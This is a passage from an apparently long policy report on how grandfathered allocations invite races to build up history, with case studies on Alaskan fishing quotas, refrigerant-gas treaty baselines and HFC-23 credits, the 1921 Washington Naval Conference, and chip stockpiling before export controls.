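The fleet figures can't show how much of the growth came from owners racing to build up catch history. Foreign boats had left the sablefish fishery by 1987, which made room for American ones, and a new type of hook had doubled each boat's fishing power. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, found that most new sablefish boats came from Alaska's salmon fleet and that their owners were supplementing their income. The longline fleet had also been growing fast since 1983, well before the council's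 1987 announcement. The number of sablefish owners peaked in 1988, but a race for quota should have drawn in more in 1989 and 1990, as quotas became more likely. The managers' testimony is good evidence that some owners raced, but it doesn't show how many did.

A single halibut landing in three years was enough to make a boat owner eligible for quota. About 5,480 owners qualified, 41 percent more than had fished in the busiest year, and many of them had fished only occasionally.

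### Control dates

US fishery managers can try to prevent this race by publishing a control date, a notice that people who enter a fishery after a certain day, or catch landed after it, may not count if the managers later limit access. Managers can set the date years before they settle on a rule. Owners who believe the notice have no reason to build a record after that day. But the notice doesn't guarantee that later fishing won't count, and publishing it reveals that valuable rights may be coming. Owners who doubt that the date will last could respond by fishing more to build a record.

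Owners off Alaska had good reason to doubt. The council and the federal government set early cutoff dates for three groups of fisheries and kept none of them:

| Fishery | Early cutoff | What came later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halibut | 31 December 1978 | A 1983 proposal accepted anyone with a landing in 1978–1982; the final programme required one in 1988–1990 |
| Sablefish | 26 September 1985 | The final programme required a landing in 1988–1990 |
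| Groundfish and crab | A date set in 1989 | The council moved it to 24 June 1992 |

The government issued the sablefish control date for the Gulf of Alaska in February 1986 as a final rule rather than an informal warning, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska Federal Register Rules and Notices*. The council still counted landings up to the end of 1990. Only 244 owners had landed sablefish in 1985, but 1,094 eventually received quota. Owners who stayed out because of the notice got no quota, even though those who ignored it and fished from 1986 to 1990 could get a full share.

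Pautzke and Oliver explain why the cutoff dates slipped. They thought an immediate moratorium without warning would work best, but federal law required a full analysis and long public consultation first. Policymakers were reluctant to apply a date retroactively, and government lawyers doubted that it was legal. The cutoff therefore tended to move from when managers first saw the problem to the day of the council's final vote.

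The council also wanted the first quotas to go to people who were still fishing. That aim conflicts with an early cutoff date, and the conflict grows with each year of delay. By 1991, a strict 1985 cutoff would have shut out much of the working sablefish fleet. Some owners had bet that the control date would not be enforced, and they were right, because there were now too many of them for enforcement to be practical.

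The cutoff at the end of 1990 did hold. It was part of the final formula rather than a formal control date, but it faced the same pressure because the programme took another four years to start. The CFEC, Alaska's commission on access to commercial fisheries, studied this gap. Some people who owned vessels or held permits between 1991 and 1994 received no initial quota, and some of them felt that those years should have counted. The date probably survived partly because it had a group to defend it, which the 1985 date lacked. By then more than 5,600 owners stood to receive quota under the formula, and every newcomer would have reduced their shares.

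### A simulation of the high seas

Because Alaska limited catches, the race there did more to waste money than to deplete fish stocks. Few such limits apply on the high seas, the 62 percent of the ocean that lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. Costello and Grainger simulated what would happen there if fishing firms came to expect a market in catch rights. No such market exists, so their figures come from a model rather than from observed fishing.

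The model uses satellite tracking of 4,898 large fishing vessels in 2018 and treats each vessel as a separate firm. It assumes that no existing or expected rule affected fishing that year, so each vessel's productivity can be inferred from its estimated catch. All the fish form a single stock of 32 million tonnes and sell for $1,500 a tonne. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, and each firm ignores its own effect on the stock. Every firm is certain that the market will come and values a dollar received then at 90 cents.

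Suppose each tonne caught before the market starts will earn a firm rights worth $500. Those rights are worth $450 to the firm today, so it fishes as though the price were $1,950 a tonne, 30 percent higher than the actual $1,500. From any given stock, it would catch 30 percent more. But when all the firms do this, the stock shrinks by 45 percent, and the total catch ends up 28 percent lower than before even though the firms are fishing harder.

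These results are for the period before the market starts, once the stock has settled. Welfare here means the fishing firms' combined yearly profit and leaves out any wider value of the fish.

| What firms expect | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) | Welfare ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Grandfathering | 18 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Auction of all rights | 32 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
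| For comparison: a market that starts at once | 51 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Welfare falls by half when fishers expect grandfathering. When they expect an auction, they don't race to build up catch history, but ordinary overfishing continues until the market opens. The last row shows how much better the fishery would do if the market could start immediately, though Costello and Grainger consider an immediate start impractical.

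Another version of the model follows the stock year by year, with firms expecting the market for 20 years before it opens. The promised rights are worth more to a firm as the opening date approaches, so the incentive to overfish is strongest just before the market starts. Overfishing leaves a smaller stock, which takes longer to rebuild once the market opens.

The assumption of certainty probably makes the effect larger than it would be in practice. In the model, the stock falls in a straight line as the expected reward rises, so if firms thought the market had a 50 percent chance of being created, they would reduce the stock to about 25 million tonnes instead of 18, which is still a large drop. The more serious limitation is that nobody has checked the prediction against real behaviour. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Grainger works, reported in 2023 that measuring actual anticipation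 effects was one of his next research goals.

The model also leaves out a possible benefit of grandfathering. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011) argue in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* that fishers create part of a fishery's profit by finding stocks, investing and organising among themselves, and that they will do more of this if they expect to keep the rights that result. In the simulation, a firm's productivity never changes, so allocating quota by past catch can only do harm. Rewarding past catch may be worthwhile if it mostly reflects the work of discovering and developing a fishery. On the high seas in 2018, however, thousands of vessels were already working known stocks, so it would mostly have reflected how many fish each firm had taken.

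### Fishing before a marine reserve closes

In the simulation, firms that expect an auction don't front-load by fishing harder before they have to buy rights. A study of a real closure suggests that fishers may front-load. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) examined the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California. The island nation of Kiribati, which the area belongs to, closed it to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015.

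McDermott and colleagues used satellite data to measure daily hours of fishing from 2012 to 2016. They compared the Phoenix Islands with the waters around Kiribati's two other island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats fish mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar national rules. Until August 2013, fishing in the two areas followed nearly identical trends. Using Google search activity, they found the first public mention of a full closure on 1 September 2013. From then on, fishing rose in the Phoenix Islands but not in the comparison waters. They estimated the increase at 130 percent, enough to cancel out the first year and a half of the ban.

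This is front-loading and not a baseline race, because no boat could fish commercially in the reserve after the closure, however much it had caught there before. The extra fishing also continued until the closure, which is consistent with front-loading.

The increase is still somewhat surprising. If anyone may fish in an area, boats should keep arriving until there is no profit left, and a coming ban doesn't make further trips profitable. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the area was not fully open. Kiribati controlled access to its waters, and some fleets knew them much better than others. Consistent with this, each fleet's fishing rose roughly in proportion to how much it already fished there.

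Other researchers dispute that the ban caused the surge. In a 2018 reply, Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues attributed it to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and noted that fishing also surged in other countries' waters and on the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had adjusted for sea surface temperature and found the same pattern, and their comparison waters showed no surge. But if the El Niño drew more tuna to the Phoenix Islands than to the islands on either side, the 130 percent figure would include the El Niño's effect.

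A later closure in the Atlantic shows how easy that mistake is to make. The United States announced the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument, an area off New England, in September 2016 and closed it to most commercial fishing two months later. In *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, Lynham (2022) found that tuna boats appeared inside the boundary during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But activity just outside the boundary also rose, because fishing was good across the whole area that autumn, and Lynham found no evidence of a rush to beat the ban. The test was fairly weak, since less than 1 percent of the fleets' activity had ever taken place inside the monument and the boats had only two months to respond.

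## Refrigerant gases: national baselines and credits for destroying waste gas

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, limits each country's use of certain gases, many of them refrigerants, to a percentage of what that country used in named baseline years. For developing countries, those years have usually come after the agreement that named them, so many governments have known in advance which years would count, whereas European factory owners and Alaskan boat owners had to guess.

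### How the treaty sets national limits

The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. This leaves out gas that factories destroy or turn into other chemicals but includes gas that importers store, so a country can raise its recorded consumption without using more gas.

The treaty first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to cut from their level in 1986, the year before the agreement. For developing countries, the baseline was their average level from 1995 to 1997. Many users replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less harm to the ozone layer. In 2007, governments agreed to tighter HCFC limits for developing countries, with the average of 2009 and 2010 as the baseline.

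A later group of replacements, HFCs, does not destroy ozone but warms the climate strongly. Governments added HFCs to the treaty on 15 October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda. Under this Kigali Amendment, a country's baseline is its average yearly HFC consumption over three years, plus a percentage of its older HCFC baseline. The second part leaves room for countries to replace HCFCs with HFCs. The terms below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*. (The Secretariat is the UN office that administers the treaty.)

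| Countries | HFC baseline years | Share of HCFC baseline added | Baseline years relative to the 2016 agreement | First limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15 percent | 3 to 5 years before | 90 percent of baseline from 2019 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25 percent | 3 to 5 years before | 95 percent from 2020 |
| Most developing countries (Group 1) | 2020–2022 | 65 percent | 4 to 6 years after | 100 percent from 2024 |
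| India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and six Gulf states (Group 2) | 2024–2026 | 65 percent | 8 to 10 years after | 100 percent from 2028 |

Group 2 got later dates because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot climates.

Past baseline years would have held developing countries to the low HFC use they had before air conditioning became common there. Future baseline years avoided this but gave governments time to increase that use and raise their baselines. Developed countries had less opportunity to do so, but their baseline years fell within the seven years of negotiations that the Ozone Secretariat describes in *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), so a government could have guessed that those years might count.

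No country could influence the HCFC part of its baseline after 2016, because the years that determined it were over. This part corresponds to the fixed amount F in Costello and Grainger's model. Extra consumption could increase only the HFC part.

### What an extra tonne adds to the limit

Belize shows how much one year's data can affect a country's baseline. It reported unusually high HFC consumption for 2021 and later asked to correct the figure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) gives both sets of data. The HCFC part in this table is the published baseline minus the HFC average, and the corrected baseline is calculated from it. All figures are in tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

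| | First reported | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 73,601 | 74,940 |
| 2021 | 1,137,903 | 112,035 |
| 2022 | 121,648 | 128,839 |
| Three-year HFC average | 444,384 | 105,271 |
| HCFC part | 57,879 | 57,879 |
| Baseline | 502,263 | 163,150 |

This was a reporting error and not a race, since Belize itself asked for the lower figure. But an error in one year's data had tripled the baseline, which would have let the country consume about four times what it consumed in 2024.

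Real consumption enters the formula in the same way. One extra tonne in 2021 lets a Group 1 country consume a third of a tonne more in every year from 2024 to 2028. The gain shrinks as the limits fall to 90, 70 and then 50 percent of the baseline. By the end of 2044, the gain totals about 5.5 tonnes, and from 2045 the country can consume another 0.07 tonnes each year. For Group 2, an extra tonne in 2026 allows about 5.3 more tonnes in total between 2028 and 2046.

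This also penalizes early action. If a Group 2 country cuts its consumption by a tonne in 2026, it gives up 5.3 tonnes of later consumption. Its government can protect the baseline by waiting until 2027 to restrict imports, without having to encourage them.

A higher limit is worth something only to a country that would otherwise reach it, which weakens the incentive. China consumed 572 million tonnes in 2024, against a baseline of 905 million. If its consumption stayed at that level, it would not exceed its falling limit until 2040.

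The limit also applies to the country rather than to individual importers, so an importer that buys more gas raises the limit for its competitors as well as itself. It has a strong reason to race only if it expects the government to divide the limit among importers according to their past imports.

### CFC production before the Montreal Protocol

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2005), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs that producers had raced to increase output before the original treaty. Producers had some warning because 43 countries agreed in March 1985 to negotiate a binding treaty in 1987, but nobody yet knew that 1986 would be the baseline year.

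World production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year between 1974, when two chemists published evidence that CFCs destroy ozone, and 1982. From 1983 to 1987 it grew by about 6 percent a year. Economic growth could have caused the reversal, so Auffhammer and colleagues adjusted for national income and the price of oil, a raw material for CFCs. They estimated how US producers and those elsewhere, mostly in Europe and Japan, responded to each other's output. The table shows how many extra tonnes one side made for each extra tonne the other made.

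| Period | US producers | Producers elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

They conclude that producers outside the US became more aggressive as the treaty approached, and that strategic behaviour added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the years just before it, roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs made up to then.

The estimates don't support so firm a conclusion. Most of the change outside the US came between 1975 and 1982, before the negotiations could have caused it. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute that shift to the 1978 US ban on nonessential aerosols, which most foreign producers did not face. But the figure of 200,000 tons compares 1983–1987 with 1958–1974, so it includes the earlier shift. Between the last two periods, the foreign response rose only from 1.69 to 1.78, a difference smaller than the standard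 error of either estimate. A separate test found that the pattern changed in 1983, but it can't show why. The analysis rests on 30 yearly figures for two large groups of producers.

The early-action penalty is easier to establish because it follows from the rule. The US, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned nonessential aerosols in 1978. Any resulting reduction in their 1986 CFC use lowered their baselines by the same amount.

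### HFC use in the Kigali baseline years

HFC consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and then began to fall. The Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement because these countries had no limits to meet until 2024. A race to raise baselines would produce the same pattern, particularly if importers stockpiled gas in 2022 and then bought less in 2023.

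Growing demand for cooling can explain the rise up to 2022. When governments met in Kigali, world HFC consumption was already growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, as people bought more cooling equipment and manufacturers replaced older gases. At that rate it would have grown by 77 to 131 percent between 2016 and 2022 without any race. Growing demand explains the fall after 2022 less well, but countries were also preparing for the 2024 limits, and manufacturers were introducing other refrigerants.

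Group 2 offers a useful comparison, because its baseline period began two years after Group 1's ended. If governments or importers were racing, consumption in these countries should be rising now. By late August 2026, five of the ten had reported for both 2024 and 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat:

| Country | 2024 (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
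| Saudi Arabia | 36.3 | 30.1 | −17 percent |
| Pakistan | 9.8 | 12.5 | +27 percent |
| Kuwait | 4.1 | 3.8 | −6 percent |
| Oman | 2.3 | 1.8 | −20 percent |
| Bahrain | 1.8 | 2.0 | +9 percent |

Together, the five consumed 7 percent less in 2025 than in 2024, so there was no general surge. The comparison could still change because India, which consumed 66.8 million tonnes in 2024, had not yet reported for 2025, and the last baseline year was still under way. Consumption in 2024 may also have already been unusually high.

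The United Arab Emirates reported 149 million tonnes for 2024, more than twice as much as India, which has over 100 times as many people. Unless the country corrects it, the 2024 figure alone will add about 50 million tonnes to its yearly limit from 2028. The Secretariat doesn't explain the number. It could be an error like Belize's, or importers could have stockpiled a large amount of gas, whether or not they meant to raise the baseline.

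A baseline well above later consumption doesn't prove that a country raced to build up its use, because the baseline also includes an HCFC component. China's baseline is 58 percent above its 2024 consumption, but the HCFC component alone put Belize's corrected baseline 55 percent above its average HFC use in the baseline years.

Countries can also raise their baselines by revising old data. Mali, which consumed almost four times its limit in 2025, has asked to raise its reported consumption for 2020 from 81,130 tonnes to 1.4 million, with similar increases for 2021 and 2022. Armenia and Somalia have also asked for upward revisions, and the treaty's compliance committee was still considering all three requests in August 2026. These may be honest corrections, since the Secretariat reports that better data collection has exposed errors in several baselines, but a country has a much stronger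 reason to look for missing consumption once it has exceeded its limit.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Some of the clearest evidence of gaming in this industry comes from individual factories. Plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for some plastics, typically also produce 1.5 to 4 tonnes of a waste gas, HFC-23, for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. They can burn the waste gas cheaply, but plants in developing countries had little reason to do so until somebody paid them.

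In the 2000s, the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol, began to pay factories to destroy the waste gas HFC-23. Projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions, and polluters in developed countries bought the credits to help meet their limits. The market counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, burning the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Nineteen HFC-23 projects earned more than 540 million credits, about a third of all credits the mechanism issued.

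Suppose a plant creates 3 tonnes of HFC-23 waste gas for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 it makes, and a credit sells for €10. Making one more tonne of HCFC-22 creates 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, and burning that gas earns 351 credits. After paying €1 per credit to burn it, the owner earns about €3,200, before selling any refrigerant.

Regulators capped each plant's credits based on its past output and waste ratio, to prevent plants from producing waste for the credits. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, describe the version of the rule that covered most plants. The yearly cap was the plant's highest HCFC-22 output in any year from 2001 to 2004, multiplied by its lowest waste ratio in those years or by 3 percent, whichever was lower. Only plants that had operated for at least three of those years could take part.

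The rule used the lowest ratio, so a plant gained nothing by creating more waste per tonne in a single year. But it also used the highest output, and one unusually busy year could raise the cap for a crediting period of seven years or more. Regulators announced the programme in 2003 and counted output through 2004, so owners had at least a year to raise their caps by producing more.

Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research that found plants had done this. Their own estimate compares each plant's actual cap with the cap implied by its 2002 output and normal growth. They attribute about 3,400 of the roughly 41,500 tonnes of HFC-23 credited between 2006 and 2013 to inflated baselines. The estimate depends heavily on what they count as normal growth. They assumed that HCFC-22 output in all developing countries would grow by about 26,000 tonnes a year, but two studies they cite found that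 China's output alone grew by 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year. Rising demand for refrigerants could therefore explain some or all of the supposed inflation.

Demand is a much less convincing explanation for what happened once crediting began, because customers' need for refrigerant would not normally disappear just as a factory used up its credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. One Chinese plant sharply reduced or stopped HCFC-22 production after it reached its cap. Munnings and colleagues found similar behavior at a Mexican plant, where monthly output fell below a quarter of its average. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in a 2010 reply to the World Bank (EIA) that several plants produced exactly the amount eligible for credits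 each year, whereas their output had been lower or more variable before they could earn credits.

Russian plants earned credits under a separate Kyoto programme called Joint Implementation. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) covers all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas. Three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011, as Carbon Pulse reported in *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The plants then produced more waste gas than they ever had before.

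According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), at least two plants produced more waste gas without a matching increase in their main product. This makes the Russian evidence stronger than the output figures from China and Mexico, because higher demand would have increased production of both the main product and the waste. However, the plants were responding to a payment already on offer, not to a share they hoped to receive later.

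The rules changed after campaigners asked for a revision and a UN panel confirmed the loopholes. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). The replacement kept the historical cap on output but lowered the maximum waste ratio from 3 percent to 1 percent. An extra tonne of HCFC-22 would earn at most 117 credits instead of 351. The new limit was below the 1.37 percent achieved by one especially efficient plant, so a plant could no longer earn more credits by generating more waste gas per tonne. Schneider had proposed a strict benchmark of this kind.

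New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues think such bans were probably unjustified if the only reason was that plants had received too many credits. The caps on credits stayed fixed while HCFC-22 output would probably have grown, so plants also burned a lot of gas for which they received no credit. In the middle version of their most realistic case, the excess credits and the uncredited burning almost exactly cancel out. Under their other growth assumptions, the results range from about 118 million tonnes of extra CO2-equivalent emissions to a reduction of 503 million tonnes.

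## Battleship tonnage at the Washington Naval Conference

Rival governments have also divided military power according to what each already had. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all paying for new battleships, and each new programme gave the others a reason to start their own. At a conference in Washington that winter, they agreed to stop these programmes and fix the sizes of their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships were so few and so large that the three governments spent weeks arguing over a single one, Japan's Mutsu.

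### The American proposal

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, presented the plan on the opening day, 12 November 1921. Foreign delegates had expected an exchange of formalities, according to *Japan's Pacific Policy* (Kawakami, 1922), a collection of Kawakami's reports for American newspapers.

*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the full plan, which centred on capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The three navies would start no new ones for ten years and would scrap those they were building, along with many older ones.

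| | New ships to scrap (tons when complete) | Older ships to scrap (tons) | Ships to keep (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 15 (618,000) | 15 (227,740) | 18 (500,650) |
| Britain | 4 (172,000) | 19 (411,375) | 22 (604,450) |
| Japan | 7 (289,100) | 10 (159,828) | 10 (299,700) |

Britain would keep more tonnage than the United States at first because its ships were older. The Spectator (1921) reported that once the navies began replacing ships, the ceilings would be 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 tons for Japan.

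### How the Americans counted unfinished ships

Hughes denied that he had chosen a ratio for Japan. In a telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that he had used existing strength, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships. According to a reporter's cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, a half-built ship counted as half its tonnage. Hughes wrote that by this measure Japan's strength was closer to 50 percent of America's than to 60, so an offer of 60 percent was generous.

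Unfinished ships mattered so much because the Americans had far more of them than anyone else. The next table uses the tonnages in the American plan to show the effect of counting unfinished ships at zero or in full. The figure for Mutsu, 33,800 tons, is from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*.

| What counts | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
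| Finished ships, without Mutsu | 728,390 | 1,015,825 | 459,528 | 63 percent |
| Finished ships, with Mutsu | 728,390 | 1,015,825 | 493,328 | 68 percent |
| All ships at their planned size | 1,346,390 | 1,187,825 | 748,628 | 56 percent |

The American claim to equality with Britain also depended on unfinished ships. Britain was 39 percent ahead in finished ships, although its total includes some that it had already scrapped. The United States had spent over $330 million on 15 ships that it offered to destroy, and counting them still gave it a larger share. If it had held back on building before the conference, its claim would have been weaker. Regulators who based AI allowances on past development would similarly have to decide whether to count unfinished training runs.

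Hughes's own estimate for Japan is lower than any in the table. This may be because the American ships were further along than the Japanese ones. Some of the American ships were 60 to over 80 percent complete, whereas Japan had not yet begun building two of its seven ships. Hughes's experts may also have left out the oldest ships, which would have lowered Japan's estimate.

Japanese experts had their own ways of counting. Kawakami reprints a table from a Tokyo newspaper that compares the fleets in six ways, with or without older ships and with or without unfinished ones. Japan's strength comes out at anywhere from 61 to 83 percent of America's. The experts thought that the fairest count was all existing ships, which gave 73 percent, and they asked for 70. (The newspaper credited Japan with about 40,000 more tons of existing ships than the American figures imply, even with Mutsu included.)

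The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. American planners broadly agreed, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent. Each government could call its preferred ratio "existing strength" because nobody had defined the term in advance.

Britain may have gone further and added ships to the count just before the conference. It had not begun building any of its four new ships. The naval history website Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. If so, this is the closest the episode came to a baseline race, and it cost little, since Britain had set aside only about $2.5 million.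 Hughes counted the ships' full 172,000 tons as a British sacrifice. Kawakami complained that Japan got no such credit for two planned battleships on which it had already spent $15 million.

### The dispute over Mutsu

The naval dockyard at Yokosuka began building Mutsu in June 1918 and launched it in May 1920. A launched ship is afloat but may still need months of work. Mutsu's official date of commissioning, or formal entry into the navy, was 24 October 1921, 19 days before Hughes spoke. His plan nevertheless listed it as "launched" and put it among the unfinished ships to be scrapped.

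Mutsu's exact state of completion hardly affected the ratio. If the ship was 98 percent complete instead of 100, Hughes's method would have taken less than 700 tons off Japan's total. But completion mattered much more for scrapping, because the plan would have spared the newest finished ships and scrapped every unfinished one. European cement plants just below an output threshold faced a similar cutoff, which gave them a strong reason to raise their output above it.

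Japanese newspapers argued that because the navy had already commissioned Mutsu, Hughes should spare it as he had spared the newest American battleship. The ship also mattered greatly to the Japanese public. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) quotes the historian George Herring, who writes that schoolchildren's collections had helped pay for it. Kawakami adds that Japanese engineers had designed it, and that Japan had too little steel to replace it quickly if foreign relations worsened.

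The Japanese government was more flexible about the ratio. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, Warren reported in early December that Japan's foreign minister would yield on it as part of a wider Pacific agreement that would also limit fortifications. Japan then accepted 60 percent. According to Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, the acceptance was unconditional, but Admiral Kato, Japan's chief delegate, accompanied it with an earnest plea to keep Mutsu.

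From 12 December, Hughes and Kato met privately with Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate. By then the argument was about the ships' quality. Naval designers had learned a great deal from the Battle of Jutland in 1916. If Japan kept Mutsu, it would have two battleships designed since then, while the United States would have one. Hughes said that in that case the United States and Britain would have to build ships.

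On 13 December Hughes proposed to finish two American battleships. Balfour objected that this would leave Britain behind, because its newest ship, Hood, was designed before Jutland and only altered afterwards. He asked to build two of the large ships that Britain had ordered before the conference. Kato was willing to agree on his own authority, but Hughes refused because ships that big would upset the balance between Britain and the United States. The next day Balfour accepted two smaller ships of up to 35,000 tons each by the British measure, or 37,000 by the American.

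Hughes announced the settlement on 15 December:

| | Gains | Scraps in return | Tonnage kept under the first plan | Tonnage kept after the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Keeps Mutsu | 1 older ship | 299,700 | 313,300 |
| United States | Finishes 2 ships | 2 older ships | 500,650 | 525,850 |
| Britain | Builds 2 ships | 4 older ships | 604,450 | 582,050 |
| Total | 5 ships | 7 older ships | 1,404,800 | 1,421,200 |

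(Kawakami's text prints the new British total as 592,050, but the other figures in the announcement add up only if it is 582,050.)

The total rose by just 16,400 tons, or about 1 percent, because the three navies gave up seven older ships in exchange. That understates the change, since Hughes's first proposal would have left them with five fewer modern battleships. The long-term ceilings also rose by 5 percent, to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan.

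One ship had such a large effect on the ceilings because the shares had to stay at 5:5:3. Each extra ton for Japan required another 1.67 tons for each of the other two, or 4.33 tons in all. Japan's ceiling rose by 15,000 tons, so the combined ceiling rose by 65,000.

The four developers in the earlier example were dividing a fixed total, so one could gain only if the others lost. The governments in Washington held the ratio fixed and let the total grow, which was easier to agree on because none of them became weaker relative to a rival. If governments settled a dispute over risk allowances this way, they would accept a higher total probability of catastrophe.

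The negotiators also never had to decide whether Mutsu was finished. Japan kept Mutsu because it would not give the ship up and the United States and Britain would accept two ships each as compensation. The two American ships were about 90 percent complete, and Britain had not started on its two.

### Did Japan hurry to finish the ship?

Mutsu's hull was already afloat in May 1920, before Warren Harding, whose government called the conference, became president. The conference could therefore have affected only the last stage of the ship's construction. Nobody outside the American government knew Hughes's rule until he announced it, but Japanese officials could have guessed that a ship in service would be harder to bargain away than one still under construction.

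Accounts of Mutsu's condition conflict. On 13 December, seven weeks after the official commissioning date, Kawakami wrote that Japan had completed the ship in October but would commission it in December. Three days later he described it as "fully equipped for commission". He was arguing Japan's side, so he had no obvious reason to make the ship sound less ready than it was. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy battleship Mutsu, c. 1925*, a page on a hobby site, also describes the ship as still fitting out when the conference opened. Kawakami may have been mistaken, or the navy may have commissioned Mutsu before it was ready, which would have improved Japan's claim without speeding up the work.

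Neither account shows that the dockyard sped up work on Mutsu. To test that, a historian would need the completion date the dockyard had planned before the United States called the conference. If Mutsu was due in early 1922 but entered service in October 1921, the conference would be a likely reason. If it was always due that autumn, Japan was just finishing a ship it had planned years earlier.

The American plan would have limited any rush to build smaller warships. Navies could have finished every cruiser, destroyer and submarine whose keel they had laid by 11 November 1921, the day before Hughes announced the plan. After that, they could only have replaced old ships or built up to a fixed tonnage allowance, so a navy that had already reached its allowance could not have enlarged its fleet by quickly laying more keels. The 11 November cutoff was a look-back date, meaning one earlier than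 the rule's announcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also uses a look-back date, 1 January 1967, to define a nuclear-weapon state. But the final naval treaty did not limit each navy's total tonnage of these smaller ships, so the three powers could keep building them.

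## Chip stockpiling before export controls, and AI laws that exempt existing models

The American plan of 1921 would have left navies no time to start extra cruisers or submarines, but buyers of AI hardware have usually had more warning. Before several recent US and Dutch export controls, Chinese companies had months to buy chips, memory and chipmaking machines, and they bought large quantities.

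### Lithography machines in 2023

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It has never sold its most advanced kind to China. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would require export licences for some of the next-best kind, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML could keep shipping these under licence until the end of the year. According to TrendForce, from January 2024 it could no longer send China the NXT:2000i or any more advanced DUV model, or supply two older models to China's advanced chip factories.

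Chinese purchases rose sharply before that date. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. Counterpoint Research puts the share at 39 percent in the fourth quarter. China's share for the whole year was 29 percent, about 15 points higher than in 2022, according to TechNode (2024). Third-quarter sales to China were about €2.4 billion, more than three times the quarterly average for 2022.

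Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed the jump to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". Fortune (2024) also reported a rush ahead of the Dutch rules. According to Innovation Origins, ASML said instead that customers had ordered these machines in 2022 and that the restrictions did not cover them. Its chief executive also said that ASML had previously shipped too few machines to its Chinese customers.

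Both accounts could be partly right. A company that feared wider restrictions might have ordered unrestricted machines as early as 2022. But China still accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, after the rules applied, when sales should have fallen if buyers had only moved purchases forward. Either the fear of further rules kept companies buying, or much of the demand came from ordinary factory building.

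Some buyers had less time to stockpile than they expected. ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for 2023 shipments of two advanced models of lithography machine, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

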